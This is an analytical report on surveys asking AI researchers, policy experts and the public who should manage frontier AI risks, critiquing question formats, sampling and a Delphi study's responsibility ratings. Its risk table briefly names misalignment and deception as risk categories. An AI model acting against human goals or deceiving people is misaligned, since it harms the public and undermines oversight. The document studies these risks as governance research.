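# Who experts think should be responsible for managing frontier AI risks

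## What the surveys ask, and whom they ask

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These models can write software, explain chemistry, translate and draft contracts, and other firms adapt them for their own products. This breadth also worries people, because a model that helps a student with organic synthesis may also help someone make a poison, and one that finds bugs in code can also find them for a thief. In 2023, at a summit in the United Kingdom, 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged an urgent need to understand such risks and manage them together. People still disagree about how to divide that work among the companies that build the systems, national governments, international bodies and everybody else.

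Several research teams have surveyed people who know AI well about who should be responsible for managing its risks. Their results are hard to compare because the teams define AI and responsibility differently, list different actors, and use different answer formats.

### The systems and the actors

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defined advanced AI as highly capable models or systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, and treated "frontier AI" as a synonym. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) told respondents to think about the next decade or two and about next-generation technology much more capable than what existed in 2023. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) had a broader scope. Its panel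 rated 24 kinds of AI risk over five years, including some, such as discrimination, that can come from fairly simple software. A respondent who wants governments to take charge may therefore be thinking of a current chatbot, a system built in 2040 or a program that sorts job applications.

The surveys differ as much in the actors they list. Gruetzemacher and colleagues offered three options: the companies developing AI, national governments, and a mixed group of international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations. Saeri and colleagues used seven: developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, deployers (who build a system into a product or use it inside an organisation), infrastructure providers (who supply computing power or data), governance actors, users, and "affected stakeholders", whom AI decisions affect indirectly. Governance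 actors are those who make or enforce laws, regulations, standards or guidelines for AI, including national ministries, UN agencies and technical standards committees. Schuett and colleagues named companies, governments and "stakeholder panels" made up of companies, governments, academics, civil society and affected people. For checking systems, they added third-party auditors, which are organisations independent of the developer that inspect its systems or practices.

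These lists limit what the surveys can show. Respondents who want the United Nations in charge could only tell Gruetzemacher's team by picking an option that also covered charities. Saeri's team could not record that preference at all, because a single score would cover both the UN and a national parliament. Neither list has a separate entry for academics or independent auditors.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

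Suppose a company trains a model on computers that it rents from a cloud firm, and a year later a criminal uses the model to plan a nerve agent attack. Who is responsible?

If the question is who caused the harm, the answer is the criminal and, in a weaker sense, the company that put the knowledge into the model. If the question is who could have reduced the risk, the criminal is no longer an answer. The company's engineers could have trained the model to refuse, and the cloud firm could perhaps have cut off a reckless customer, but a regulator without technical staff could have done very little. If the question is who should have reduced the risk, many people would say that a government has a duty to protect its public even if it had no part in making the model and lacks the skill to test it. Trust is a separate question, because someone can think the company is both the most able and the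 most obliged to reduce the risk, yet doubt that it will do so when that costs money.

Survey questions often combine these four ideas. Saeri and colleagues included all but trust in their definition of responsibility: obligation (how far an actor should take the lead in addressing a risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources), and causal influence (how far it causes or contributes to the harm). The panel gave one score for all three together, which the paper lists among its limitations. A 4 out of 5 for a developer may therefore mean that the developer created the problem, that only the developer can fix it, or that the developer has a duty to fix it. In written comments on toxic content, one panellist pointed to developers' knowledge of how their models work internally (capability), while another argued that users prompt the systems to produce such content (cause). The paper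 also uses "cause" in two senses. In one place it covers actors who contribute to a harm, and in another it covers those whose failure to act lets the harm happen, which could include a regulator that had no involvement with the model.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked who *should* manage risks, but they discuss the answers in terms of whom people trust. Inferring trust from these answers is natural but unreliable, since someone may favour a treaty simply because the problem crosses borders, without any opinion on whether companies are honest.

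### Regulatory and technical responsibility

Obligation also divides by the kind of job. Technical responsibility means testing systems, finding safeguards and putting them in place. Before the company releases its model, for example, its staff ask the model for help with weapons, measure how much a novice would gain from the answers, and train it to refuse. Regulatory responsibility means setting limits, checking that companies keep to them, and enforcing them. A regulator decides what test result forbids release, has somebody check the company's figures, and blocks the product if it is over the limit. That limit is a threshold, a point fixed in advance above which a system needs more scrutiny or safeguards, or has to stop.

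The division is between two jobs, and either kind of body can do either one. Schuett and colleagues note that several AI companies use their own thresholds to decide whether to pause development, so these companies partly regulate themselves. The European Union's AI Act sets a legal threshold of 10^25 operations of training computation (a one followed by 25 zeros) to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Testing is hard to classify because the same test is technical work when an engineer runs it to find a fault in a model and regulatory work when an auditor runs it to check whether the company kept to a limit.

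If a survey asks only who should "manage" risk, the question covers both jobs, and readers can't tell which one a respondent had in mind. Schuett and colleagues used separate statements on who should set thresholds, who should verify whether a system has passed one, and who should identify and carry out mitigations (measures that reduce a risk).

### Three ways to put the question

A researcher might think that developers should do the testing, national regulators should enforce limits, and a treaty should cover risks that cross borders. What a survey records of this opinion depends on the survey's form.

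A single-choice question lets Ana name only one actor. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked, "In your opinion, who should manage risks from advanced AI?", and each of the three possible answers assigned one party "the majority of risks". Ana has to leave out two of her three convictions, so her answer looks the same as that of a colleague who wants the other parties to have no role. The answers can be used to rank first choices, but they contain no information on second ones. Respondents also reached this question after rating 18 scenarios, including a war between the United States and China and human extinction, which could have made some of them more likely to choose international answers.

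Agreement questions ask Ana how far she agrees with each of a series of statements. Schuett and colleagues used 98 statements. Ana can support companies, governments and international bodies in turn, without having to choose between them. But the wording of a statement can misrepresent her view. She wants governments to set thresholds, but she will reject the statement that thresholds should be set "solely" by governments. Schuett and colleagues also concede that they never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and that the survey's subject may have suggested that they are.

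With the remaining form, Ana rates every actor. Saeri and colleagues used it in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds where experts see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The experts rated each actor for each risk on a scale from 1, "not at all responsible", to 5, "primarily responsible". Ana can give both developers and governance actors a 5, because raters may use the top rating as often as they like, even though "primarily" suggests only one actor. The ratings therefore show how much responsibility experts would give each actor, but not who should have the final say when two actors with high ratings disagree.

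### Reading a mean agreement score

Agreement surveys often report a single number for each statement, the mean agreement (M). Schuett and colleagues score "strongly disagree" as −2, "somewhat disagree" as −1, "neither agree nor disagree" as 0, "somewhat agree" as 1 and "strongly agree" as 2, then average the scores. They say the scale is common in similar research and cite, among others, a 2021 survey of machine-learning researchers by Zhang and colleagues.

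Take an invented panel of 100 people. Fifty strongly agree with a statement, 30 somewhat agree, 10 are neutral and 10 somewhat disagree:

M = (50 × 2 + 30 × 1 + 10 × 0 + 10 × (−1)) / 100 = 120 / 100 = 1.2

Eighty of the hundred agreed, but nobody could work that out from an M of 1.2. M would also be 1.2 if all hundred had agreed, 20 of them strongly and 80 somewhat.

A mean score near zero can indicate either indifference or disagreement. If all 100 respondents are neutral, M = 0, but M is also 0 if 50 strongly agree and 50 strongly disagree. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, distinguishes the two cases because it is 0 in the first and 2 in the second. The largest standard deviation that Schuett and colleagues report for any statement is 0.97, about the same as in the invented example with M = 1.2, so their panel never split into two camps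 at opposite extremes. A milder split is still possible, since 45 people who somewhat agree, 45 who somewhat disagree and 10 who are neutral would give a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.95.

The verbal labels also need careful reading. Schuett and colleagues describe a mean of 0.48 as neither agreement nor disagreement, but group a mean of −0.42, which is slightly closer to zero, with statements that participants "widely disagreed" with.

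### Who counts as an expert

Nobody keeps a register of AI experts, so each team has had to make its own. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 people who had published at one of three leading machine-learning conferences in the previous three years. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people, selected at random from those who had written papers in four AI-related categories on the preprint archive arXiv. This group also includes engineers who only apply AI tools and social scientists who study them. Schuett and colleagues invited 268 members of the expert network that advises the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, along with 111 other AI researchers. Saeri and colleagues sought risk specialists, and required at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive pieces of research on AI governance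 and risk.

The people surveyed have different kinds of expertise. A conference author may know how to make a model refuse a request but not how a treaty is enforced, while the reverse is likely true of a policy adviser or a scholar of foreign policy. Such knowledge is more useful for judging who can reduce a risk than who ought to. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement over responsibility as largely normative, a matter of how one weighs near against distant causes and where liability should sit, which more data would not settle. O’Donovan and colleagues similarly criticize a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers for the odds of human extinction. They argue that it treated respondents as having privileged access to the relevant knowledge and hid how diverse and uncertain their opinions were.

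Response rates were low. Gruetzemacher's team offered the 8,000 conference authors $50 for ten minutes, and 118 of them (about 1.5%) finished the survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started; the 4,260 responses they analysed are 4.3% of the people invited. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey.

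A low response rate biases a survey if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, and even a small difference in willingness to reply can greatly distort the results. Suppose 200 of 1,000 invited researchers want strict government control and 800 do not. If 10% of the first group and 2.5% of the second reply, the survey collects 20 answers from each, and half the field appears to support strict control when only a fifth does. In real surveys, nobody knows the true figure. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they cannot tell whether unusually worried or unusually unworried people answered their survey. Saeri and colleagues, who recruited partly through a public self-nomination form, suspect that people who volunteer for such studies worry more than their peers.

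The thresholds survey had a much higher response rate, with 166 of 379 people taking part (43.8%), though only 116 finished it. But a good response rate doesn't correct for a selective invitation list. The OECD network includes people from government, business, academia and civil society, and people who join such a network may well favor joint decision-making more than most.

| Study | Fieldwork | Panel | Size | Question form |
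|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | October 2023 | Authors at three machine-learning conferences | 118 completed | Single choice among three actors |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI-related papers | 4,260 analysed | Lists to tick, agreement with statements, one free-text question |
| Schuett and colleagues | September–October 2024 | Policy advisers and AI researchers | 166 took part, 116 completed | Agreement with 98 statements |
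| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | AI risk specialists | 272, of whom 214 completed all rounds | Rating of seven actors for each risk |

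## Surveys that ask researchers to name who should manage AI risk

In October 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers, the 118 conference authors described above, who should manage the risks of advanced AI. More than half assigned most of the responsibility to international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), as did more than half of the 400 registered American voters who answered the same question.

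| Who should manage the majority of risks | Researchers (118) | US voters (400) |
|---|---|---|
| International treaties, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs | more than 50% | more than 50% |
| National governments | less than about 35% | less than about 24% |
| Companies developing AI | about 15% | about 26% |

The paper gives the share for national governments only in a chart, so this table's figures for them are upper limits. Each is what remains of 100% after subtracting the companies' share and a bare majority for the international answer.

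The voters seem to have put companies slightly ahead of national governments, while the researchers probably put governments ahead. Companies could only have beaten governments among researchers if more than 70% had chosen the international answer, and "more than half" would be a strange way to describe a share that large.

The researcher figures come from only 118 people, so 15% is about 18 researchers. In a random sample of 118, a share near one half has a margin of error of nine points either way. The 11-point gap between the two groups over companies is still larger than chance would usually produce. But these calculations assume random samples, and a response rate of about 1.5% makes that doubtful for the researchers.

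### How a list of three options affects the result

Suppose 100 researchers each name a first choice, and 30 choose national governments, 25 a UN agency, 20 a treaty, 15 the companies, and 10 a charity or some other NGO. If a survey lists all five options separately, national governments win with 30. If it merges the UN agency, treaty and NGO options, the merged option wins with 55 and governments come second with 30, even though no researcher's preference has changed. These numbers are invented, but the totals (55, 30 and 15) fit the table above, so the real panel could have had these preferences.

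This answer option also combines arrangements that work quite differently. Treaties are promises between states. If its member states allow it, an intergovernmental organisation can employ inspectors, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. An NGO can test a model and publicise the result, but can't forbid its release. A researcher who favours testing by a small charity and one who wants a binding worldwide limit on the largest models would therefore have chosen the same answer.

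The options did not include academics, which may matter. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for tighter limits on AI, asked American adults who should determine the development of advanced AI, and its options included scientific bodies. International scientific organisations came first, national regulatory agencies second, independent scientific organisations third and the companies developing AI fourth. The order was the same for AI as capable as a human expert and for AI more capable than any human. The institute reports that around half of adults favoured one or other kind of scientific organisation, and that national agencies were a "very close second" to international scientific organisations.

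National authorities did very differently among the voters surveyed in 2023, when they trailed the international answer by at least 26 points. The longer list probably explains part of the change, since people who like international bodies could now split between scientific and other kinds. The wording may also have contributed. "National government regulatory agencies" sounds more like a body that could do the job than "national governments", and determining how a technology develops is a bigger task than managing its risks. Opinions may also have shifted in the two years between the surveys. These comparisons are much rougher than an experiment that gives different option lists to random halves of one sample.

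The other restriction in the 2023 question was that respondents could not divide the job equally. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, gives some evidence of how much this matters. It let 4,010 British adults from a randomly recruited panel choose up to two of seven actors. The shares for the seven add up to 171%, and about 3% of people chose none of them, so roughly three in four chose two. A single-choice question would not have recorded those second choices.

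International bodies also did much worse on the British list. An independent regulator came first with 41%, while international standards bodies got somewhere between 16% and 24%, even though respondents could choose two options. Standards bodies are a narrower option than treaties, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs combined, and the list offered attractive alternatives.

The two surveys also gave people different things to think about before the question on responsibility. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute ran their survey in November and December 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the survey began. Respondents first answered questions about nine uses of AI, from a list that included unlocking phones, screening job applications and vacuuming floors. A national regulator seems suitable for a product like a robot vacuum cleaner. The American voters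 and the researchers surveyed in 2023 answered their question right after the 18 scenarios of societal harm.

### Do the answers show distrust?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that respondents preferred international bodies because they distrust the incentives of companies and governments. The survey did not measure trust, so readers have to judge this explanation by how well it fits the other evidence.

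The voters thought AI risks more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, and more of them wanted development to slow down. Yet they were also more willing to leave the risks to the companies that build AI, by 26% to 15%. This is some evidence against the idea that worry about AI comes with distrust of those companies. It isn't decisive, because the groups differ in many other ways. Voters may think only the companies understand the machines, while researchers may know more about how companies behave, or have friends who work there.

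Distrust of governments is also an odd reason to choose a treaty, because governments negotiate and ratify treaties and decide whether to obey them. Intergovernmental organisations depend on governments for their money and powers, so someone who thinks governments are dishonest should expect little from them either. NGOs would be the natural choice, but nobody knows how many respondents had NGOs in mind.

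A better explanation may be that the problem crosses borders. If two countries would both prefer to develop AI carefully, but each fears that the other will rush ahead, each has a reason to rush, even if both governments are honest and competent. An agreement that lets each check on the other removes that reason. A respondent who thinks this way believes, in a sense, that national governments have bad incentives, but she could trust her own government completely and still choose the international option.

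Distrust is a better-supported explanation in the case of companies. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that AI experts at universities are much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence in companies to use AI responsibly. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, a majority of AI researchers agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting AI research priorities.

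Many researchers agree that companies have too much influence when asked about it directly, but far fewer raise it as their main worry. In free-text answers about what worried them most about AI, 3.9% of researchers wrote about power concentrated in a few hands, 3.2% about development driven by profit, and 2.1% about the behaviour of big technology companies. Together, these groups make up at most about 9% of researchers, since some answers may have been counted in more than one.

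People can also name a company without trusting it. In the British survey, 43% of 18- to 24-year-olds said the companies developing AI should be most responsible for its safe use, against 17% of those over 55. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute suggest that young people may have experienced more problems caused by technology, such as online harms, and so demand more from the developers. If that's correct, they chose companies partly because companies had let them down. We then can't infer trust from these choices, because people may pick a company they distrust or pass over a government they trust.

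### The University College London survey

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) is far larger, with 4,260 responses, although it offered no payment. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or the public sector. They reported working in 92 countries, most often the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%). The questionnaire was available only in English.

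In the survey's most direct item on responsibility, two thirds of the researchers agreed that "the people who create AI systems" should answer for what those systems do in the real world. This surprised the UCL team, who note that developers of a technology have often found it easy to pass responsibility to its users. They think the result suggests that AI researchers want to take responsibility themselves.

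That reading may be too generous. A university researcher who studies a narrow problem in computer vision, or uses AI tools to analyse medical scans, may not count herself among "the people who create AI systems". She may be thinking of staff at OpenAI or Google, and it is easy to agree that somebody else should answer for the consequences. The statement also doesn't distinguish engineers from the companies that employ them. And people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when the survey offers no alternative, so some of the same researchers might also have agreed that users should be held responsible.

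In nearly a quarter of the free-text answers, researchers raised concerns about malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI, all of which happen after a system's creators have released it. Only 3.0% wrote about irresponsible behaviour by developers or users. O'Donovan and colleagues find some evidence that researchers see scientists as responsible for the research and society as responsible for how people use it. The two-thirds majority for holding creators responsible conflicts with that division, and the team does not claim to have resolved the conflict.

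Other items touch on who should control AI without naming a manager:

- Almost all the researchers agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. This takes for granted that regulators have a part to play, but leaves open how large it should be.
- Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. More than 65% wanted some constraint, either explicit permission from the creator of the material or a way for creators to opt out.
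- Most wanted advanced AI models to be open-source, a term the survey left undefined. If it means that anyone can download and alter a model, its developer loses most of the power to prevent misuse after release, which sits awkwardly with holding the developer responsible for every impact.

The team had published a fuller account a year earlier, in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). It suggests that many researchers would also give the public only a limited role. Its summary says researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning once the technology exists and people are deciding how to use it, rather than when researchers choose what to build. Researchers also tended towards a "deficit model" of the public, assuming that people are wary of a technology because they don't understand it.

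### Where researchers and the public part

A main finding of the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation is that the two groups disagree on who should be "responsible for the safe use of AI". The summary includes no figures and does not identify which actor each group prefers. The UCL team took several questions from the 2022 British survey so that they could compare the answers. This question very likely came from there too, because that survey's question about who should be "most responsible for ensuring AI is used safely" matches the finding almost word for word.

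The public most often chose the independent regulator (41%), followed by the companies developing the technology (about 26%). Between 16% and 24% chose each of the other five actors: international standards bodies, the organisations that use AI, scientists and researchers, an oversight committee with citizen members, and the government. University scientists, whom the American survey of 2023 left out, were an option here but were not chosen especially often.

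British people seem to care whether an AI regulator is independent of the government. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute cite a 2019 government survey that listed the two as separate answers, in which 33% favoured an independent regulator and 22% a government one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues offered only "national governments". A respondent who wanted an expert regulator independent of ministers could choose that option, but might have hesitated.

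Support for such a regulator also varies greatly with the form of the question. In a later survey, the British research organisation NatCen found that 58% of the public believed an independent regulator should ensure that AI is used safely. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports a December 2025 poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 89% supported one. The three figures are not reliable evidence of a trend, because the 41% had to choose the regulator ahead of at least five other actors, whereas the 89% only had to say they were in favour. Opinion may also have moved in three years, as chatbots became part of daily life.

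The same caution applies to comparing researchers with the public. Researchers may know which kind of body can inspect a model and answer accordingly, while a member of the public may just want somebody independent. The two groups also view the technology differently. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In an Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. Voters in the American survey of 2023 were also more pessimistic than researchers. Someone who expects mostly benefits has less reason to want a powerful outside regulator, but O'Donovan and colleagues did not test whether this explains the disagreement over responsibility.

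Willingness to answer differs too. On the question about training data, 25% of the British public said they didn't know, compared with 5% of the researchers. That inflates the researchers' share for almost every substantive answer. Among researchers in universities, 47% wanted companies to get explicit permission before training on someone's work, and 37% of the public said the same. Leave out the "don't knows" on both sides and the figures come to about 49%, so the apparent gap of ten points vanishes. (This applies the 5% to university researchers, although it describes the whole sample.)

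O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading comparisons between researchers and the public too precisely, because the researchers they surveyed came from all over the world, while the public samples came from one country. They found no substantial differences on major issues between UK-based researchers and the rest.

### Whether the two surveys of researchers agree

The two surveys' findings seem to conflict. About 15% of the conference authors wanted companies to manage most of the risk, while two thirds of the UCL respondents wanted the people who create AI to be held responsible for its effects.

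The answers are compatible, because managing a risk happens before the harm and being held responsible usually comes after it. If both surveys describe the same population, 85% of researchers would choose a manager other than the companies and 67% would hold creators responsible. These groups add up to 152%, so at least 52% of researchers would want someone else to be in charge of preventing harm and would still hold the creators responsible for it.

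This is a strong assumption because the two teams surveyed different populations and asked about different technology. Gruetzemacher's team asked about future systems, while the UCL team asked about "AI systems" in general. Only about 3% of the UCL respondents mentioned human extinction or a similar catastrophe when describing their greatest worry. A researcher who associates AI with fake news and lost jobs has less reason to want a treaty than one who has just estimated the odds of extinction. The UCL results therefore neither confirm nor contradict the preference for international management.

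In a YouGov poll of the British public, 56% said the AI company is most accountable when an AI system goes rogue, and only 8% named the government or regulatory bodies. But when YouGov asked the same people about preventing such events, 61% supported stricter government regulation of AI testing, and 64% thought companies should be legally liable for the damage their systems cause. The first question alone would have understated public support for a government role.

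## A study that rates each actor's responsibility, risk by risk

In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated every actor separately for each risk, which avoids the limits of asking for a single choice. A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland recruited the 272 experts in 37 countries, surveyed them in three monthly rounds from September 2025, and published the results in June 2026.

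Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Lack of transparency had the most potential raters (163) and environmental harm the fewest (34). Five of the 24 risks are closest to the usual worries about frontier AI:

| Risk | What it covers | Experts claiming knowledge | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Systems with abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deception or weapons design | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
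| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to build or use weapons, including malware | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Misalignment | Systems acting against human goals or values | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Companies or states racing, and releasing unsafe systems as a result | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Governance failure | Rules and oversight that fall behind the technology | 155 | about 14% | 5–10% |

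The percentages are the panel's average estimates for the five years to 2030. The approximate figures and the range follow from other numbers in the paper. A catastrophe means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. "Business as usual" assumes organisations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI, and the last column assumes they make cost-effective efforts. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme events higher odds than forecasters with a proven record do. Still, readers can see from the estimates how much the panel thought was at stake when it rated who should act.

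### What happens between the rounds

Suppose a panellist gives governments a 2 for misalignment in September. In October she sees a histogram of everyone's ratings, a summary of their reasons and their anonymous comments. Her own 2 is already filled in. She can keep or change it, and she can write a comment for the others to read. In November she does the same with October's answers.

In the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in a 1963 paper on an experiment, experts exchange reasons as they would in a committee meeting, but anonymously. In a meeting, the rest may go along with a famous professor who speaks first, which is less likely when nobody knows which comment is the professor's. Exchanging reasons also clears up false disagreements, where two people hold the same opinion but have read a definition differently, so any disagreement that remains after three rounds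 is more likely to be real.

Some panellists changed their ratings after reading feedback, though others who read similar feedback did not. One raised the rating of governance actors to "highly responsible" for AI that works worse for some groups than others, after concluding that only these actors can set binding standards and that market incentives had not been enough. Another raised the rating of developers for unreliable systems, reasoning that developers know what their models can't do and fail to tell the firms that deploy them.

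Although the panellists were anonymous, a histogram showed them how many people had chosen each rating. A panellist may move towards the most common rating because she assumes that the majority knows something, or because she dislikes being in the minority. The pre-filled answers make changes less likely, since keeping an old rating takes no effort. Large language models helped to summarise the comments, and a summary that overstated one side could have changed ratings. At least one panellist wrote a rebuttal of something in an AI-written summary. The final medians don't show how much of the agreement came from better reasons, although the team has published its data for others to examine.

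### When the study counts ratings as consensus

According to the paper's methods section, a set of ratings counts as consensus if at least 90% are within one point of the median and more than 60% are exactly equal to it. The median is the middle rating when all the ratings are sorted from lowest to highest.

In an invented panel of 100 people rating developers' responsibility for a risk, 62 give a 5, 30 give a 4 and 8 give a 3. The median is 5, with 92 people within a point of it and 62 exactly on it, so the panel has reached consensus. In a second invented panel, 55 people give a 5, 40 give a 4 and 5 give a 3. The median is still 5 and 95 people are within a point of it, but the panel has not reached consensus because only 55 are exactly on it.

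This is slightly odd, because more people in the panel that didn't reach consensus chose 4 or 5. The rule is strict about the exact rating, so a lack of consensus doesn't necessarily mean that anyone excuses developers from responsibility.

The paper also states the rule in more than one way. A supplement on design decisions requires more than 50% of answers to be on the median, which would let the second panel pass. The captions of the charts that mark consensus mention only the 90% test. If 33 people answer 3, 34 answer 4 and 33 answer 5, the median is 4 and every answer is within a point of it, so the panel passes the 90% test despite being split almost evenly across three ratings. The supplement gives that kind of split as the reason for a stricter rule. It is therefore safest to read a consensus mark in the charts as meaning that few people were far from the median.

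The panel reached consensus most often at the ends of the scale. It also rated how vulnerable each actor is to each risk, from 1 to 5. It reached consensus on 81% of the actor-and-risk pairs with a median vulnerability rating of 5, compared with 14% of those rated "moderately vulnerable". The paper describes a similar pattern for responsibility but gives no percentages.

The way agreement is measured could explain some of this pattern. The scale stops at 5, so when the median is 5, at least half of the ratings must be 5, and the panel is already close to having 60% on the median. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee that. But the other test, which requires 90% of ratings to be within a point of the median, is harder to pass when the median is 5, because only ratings of 4 and 5 count, than when it is 3 and ratings of 2, 3 and 4 all count. If the charts use only the 90% test, the panel agreed far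 more often where agreement was harder to reach, and the pattern probably reflects what the experts think.

### The ratings

The paper charts the median rating for each actor on each risk, and MIT's interactive page *Responsibility* shows the ratings as a matrix, with check marks indicating consensus. The table below gives the summary ranges from the paper's text. A dash means the text gives no overall figure.

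| Actor | Responsibility (1–5) | Vulnerability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI developers | 4–5 on nearly all risks | typically 3–4 |
| Governance actors | 4–5 on most risks | – |
| Specialised AI developers | – | typically 3–4 |
| Deployers | "moderate to high" on many risks | – |
| Infrastructure providers | "comparatively low" in one passage, "moderate to high" on many risks in another | 2 on most risks |
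| Users | at most "moderate" in one passage, "moderate to high" on many risks in another | 4–5 on nearly all risks |
| Affected stakeholders | 2–3 on most risks | 4–5 on nearly all risks |

The panel holds general-purpose developers and governance actors highly or primarily responsible for almost every risk, and affected people minimally or moderately responsible. Infrastructure providers and users fall in between, but the paper describes their responsibility inconsistently, so readers interested in a cloud company's duties will need to check the ratings for individual risks.

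The panel reached consensus on general-purpose developers' responsibility for most risks, particularly those the paper groups under system safety (such as dangerous capabilities and misalignment) and malicious use (such as weapons and cyberattacks). The paper doesn't highlight the same agreement for the socioeconomic group, which includes competitive dynamics and governance failure. This difference is plausible because a developer can make its own model refuse to design a weapon but can't end a competitive race by itself.

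One panellist, commenting on weapons and cyberattacks, rates all seven actors and departs far from the panel's general view. The panellist ranks deployers as most responsible because they hold the passwords and encryption keys, run the networks and respond when something goes wrong. Specialised developers rank equally high if their systems enable cyber operations, robotics, or work in biology and chemistry. General-purpose developers, infrastructure providers and governance actors come next as "highly responsible", users are minimally responsible, and affected people are not responsible at all. The panellist thinks responsibility should depend on who controls the points where an attack happens and who can repair the damage.

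### Why panellists named developers

Most of the published comments in favour of holding developers responsible are also about control, but at an earlier stage. Developers choose a model's design and default settings, and everyone downstream inherits those choices. One panellist compared AI companies to social media platforms, where individuals are responsible for the false stories they share but the platform is the best place to intervene.

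Saeri and colleagues also argue that safeguards in the model itself are efficient, because the same model can help with malware, propaganda and weapons research, so one safeguard can reduce several risks at once. The developer can train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, and protect the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. A bank that uses the model in its own app can protect only that app. They argue that for the worst harms, action by deployers or users would come too late or be too small.

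Several panellists disagreed. One compared a general-purpose model to a knife, arguing that if the law blames manufacturers for stabbings, they will make only blunt knives, and determined attackers will switch to clubs. Another compared developers to makers of solar cells, who don't owe coal miners new jobs. The panellist argued that this duty falls on mine owners, unions or governments, and that call centres that replace staff with chatbots should likewise look after those staff.

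These comparisons fit some risks better than others. The solar cell argument seems strong for unemployment, because the employer decides whom to dismiss. The knife argument, which the panellist made about discrimination, is weaker for weapons. Unlike a knife maker, a developer can train its product to withhold a recipe for nerve gas, which few legitimate users need. The argument is somewhat stronger for cyberattacks, because attackers and defenders need the same skill.

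A different objection concerns who counts as a developer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic develop general-purpose models and also deploy them as products for the public. One panellist suspected that colleagues were confusing the two roles when they blamed developers for pollution of the information supply. A company that limits vulnerable people's access to its chatbot, for example, is acting as a deployer. If the suspicion is right, some of the responsibility that the panel gave to developers belongs to the same companies as deployers. The distinction hardly matters when one firm does both, but it matters a great deal for a model that anyone can download, because its developer may have no contact with the people who deploy it.

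### Why panellists named governments

The comments on governance actors are mostly about their authority. Only governments can require tests, make standards binding and punish companies that ignore them, and some panellists thought they owe the public this protection. One held them even more responsible than private companies. On misalignment, a panellist argued that governance actors are the only ones who can efficiently defuse a race, especially between countries, and can impose strong safety requirements on frontier models. Another described them as brokers between the companies and the affected public, needed as long as the companies' incentives differ from the public's interest.

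The sharpest dissent came from a panellist who rated governance actors "minimally responsible" for fraud and kept that rating after reading the others' comments. The panellist compared a government to a judge, who doesn't commit crimes or make lock picks and isn't considered responsible for burglary. In this view, a government's job is to hold the responsible party to account. If that job made the government responsible for the risk itself, the panellist asked, who would hold the government to account?

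This panellist doesn't want governments to do less, but describes their responsibility as regulatory and won't call it responsibility for the risk. Someone else with the same opinion about what governments should do might well have given them a 5. Courts, voters and auditors already hold regulators to account, however imperfectly, so the endless chain of governors is less of a problem than it sounds.

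The two roles can merge when the risk is governance failure. One panellist argued that AI companies deserve far more blame for the absence of regulation if they lobby against it.

### What one score and seven categories can hide

The study's responsibility score combines obligation, capability and causal influence. Developers and governments both receive high scores, but the comments suggest that developers rate highly on all three, while governments do so mainly on obligation. A panellist who averaged ratings of 5 for obligation, 3 for capability and 1 for causal influence would give a government a score of 3.

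The panel's median was 4 or 5. Perhaps panellists gave obligation the most weight. They may also have treated legal power as a capability and a failure to regulate as a cause of harm. The panellist who upgraded governance actors to "highly responsible" did both, counting enforcement powers among their capabilities and arguing that missing rules directly enable companies to release biased systems. So panellists may have meant different things by a 5 for developers and a 5 for governments.

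The category of governance actors has a similar problem. It gives a single rating to parliaments, which can pass laws, and standards committees, whose documents are binding only if a law or contract makes them so. Saeri and colleagues concede that the infrastructure providers category also combines actors with different responsibilities, such as sellers of computing power and sellers of data.

The study has no separate category for academics or civil society organisations, so they are included only when they fill another role. A researcher who uses a chatbot is a user, and one who helps write a standard is a governance actor, but the definitions don't clearly cover a university laboratory or a charity that tests models and publishes the results.

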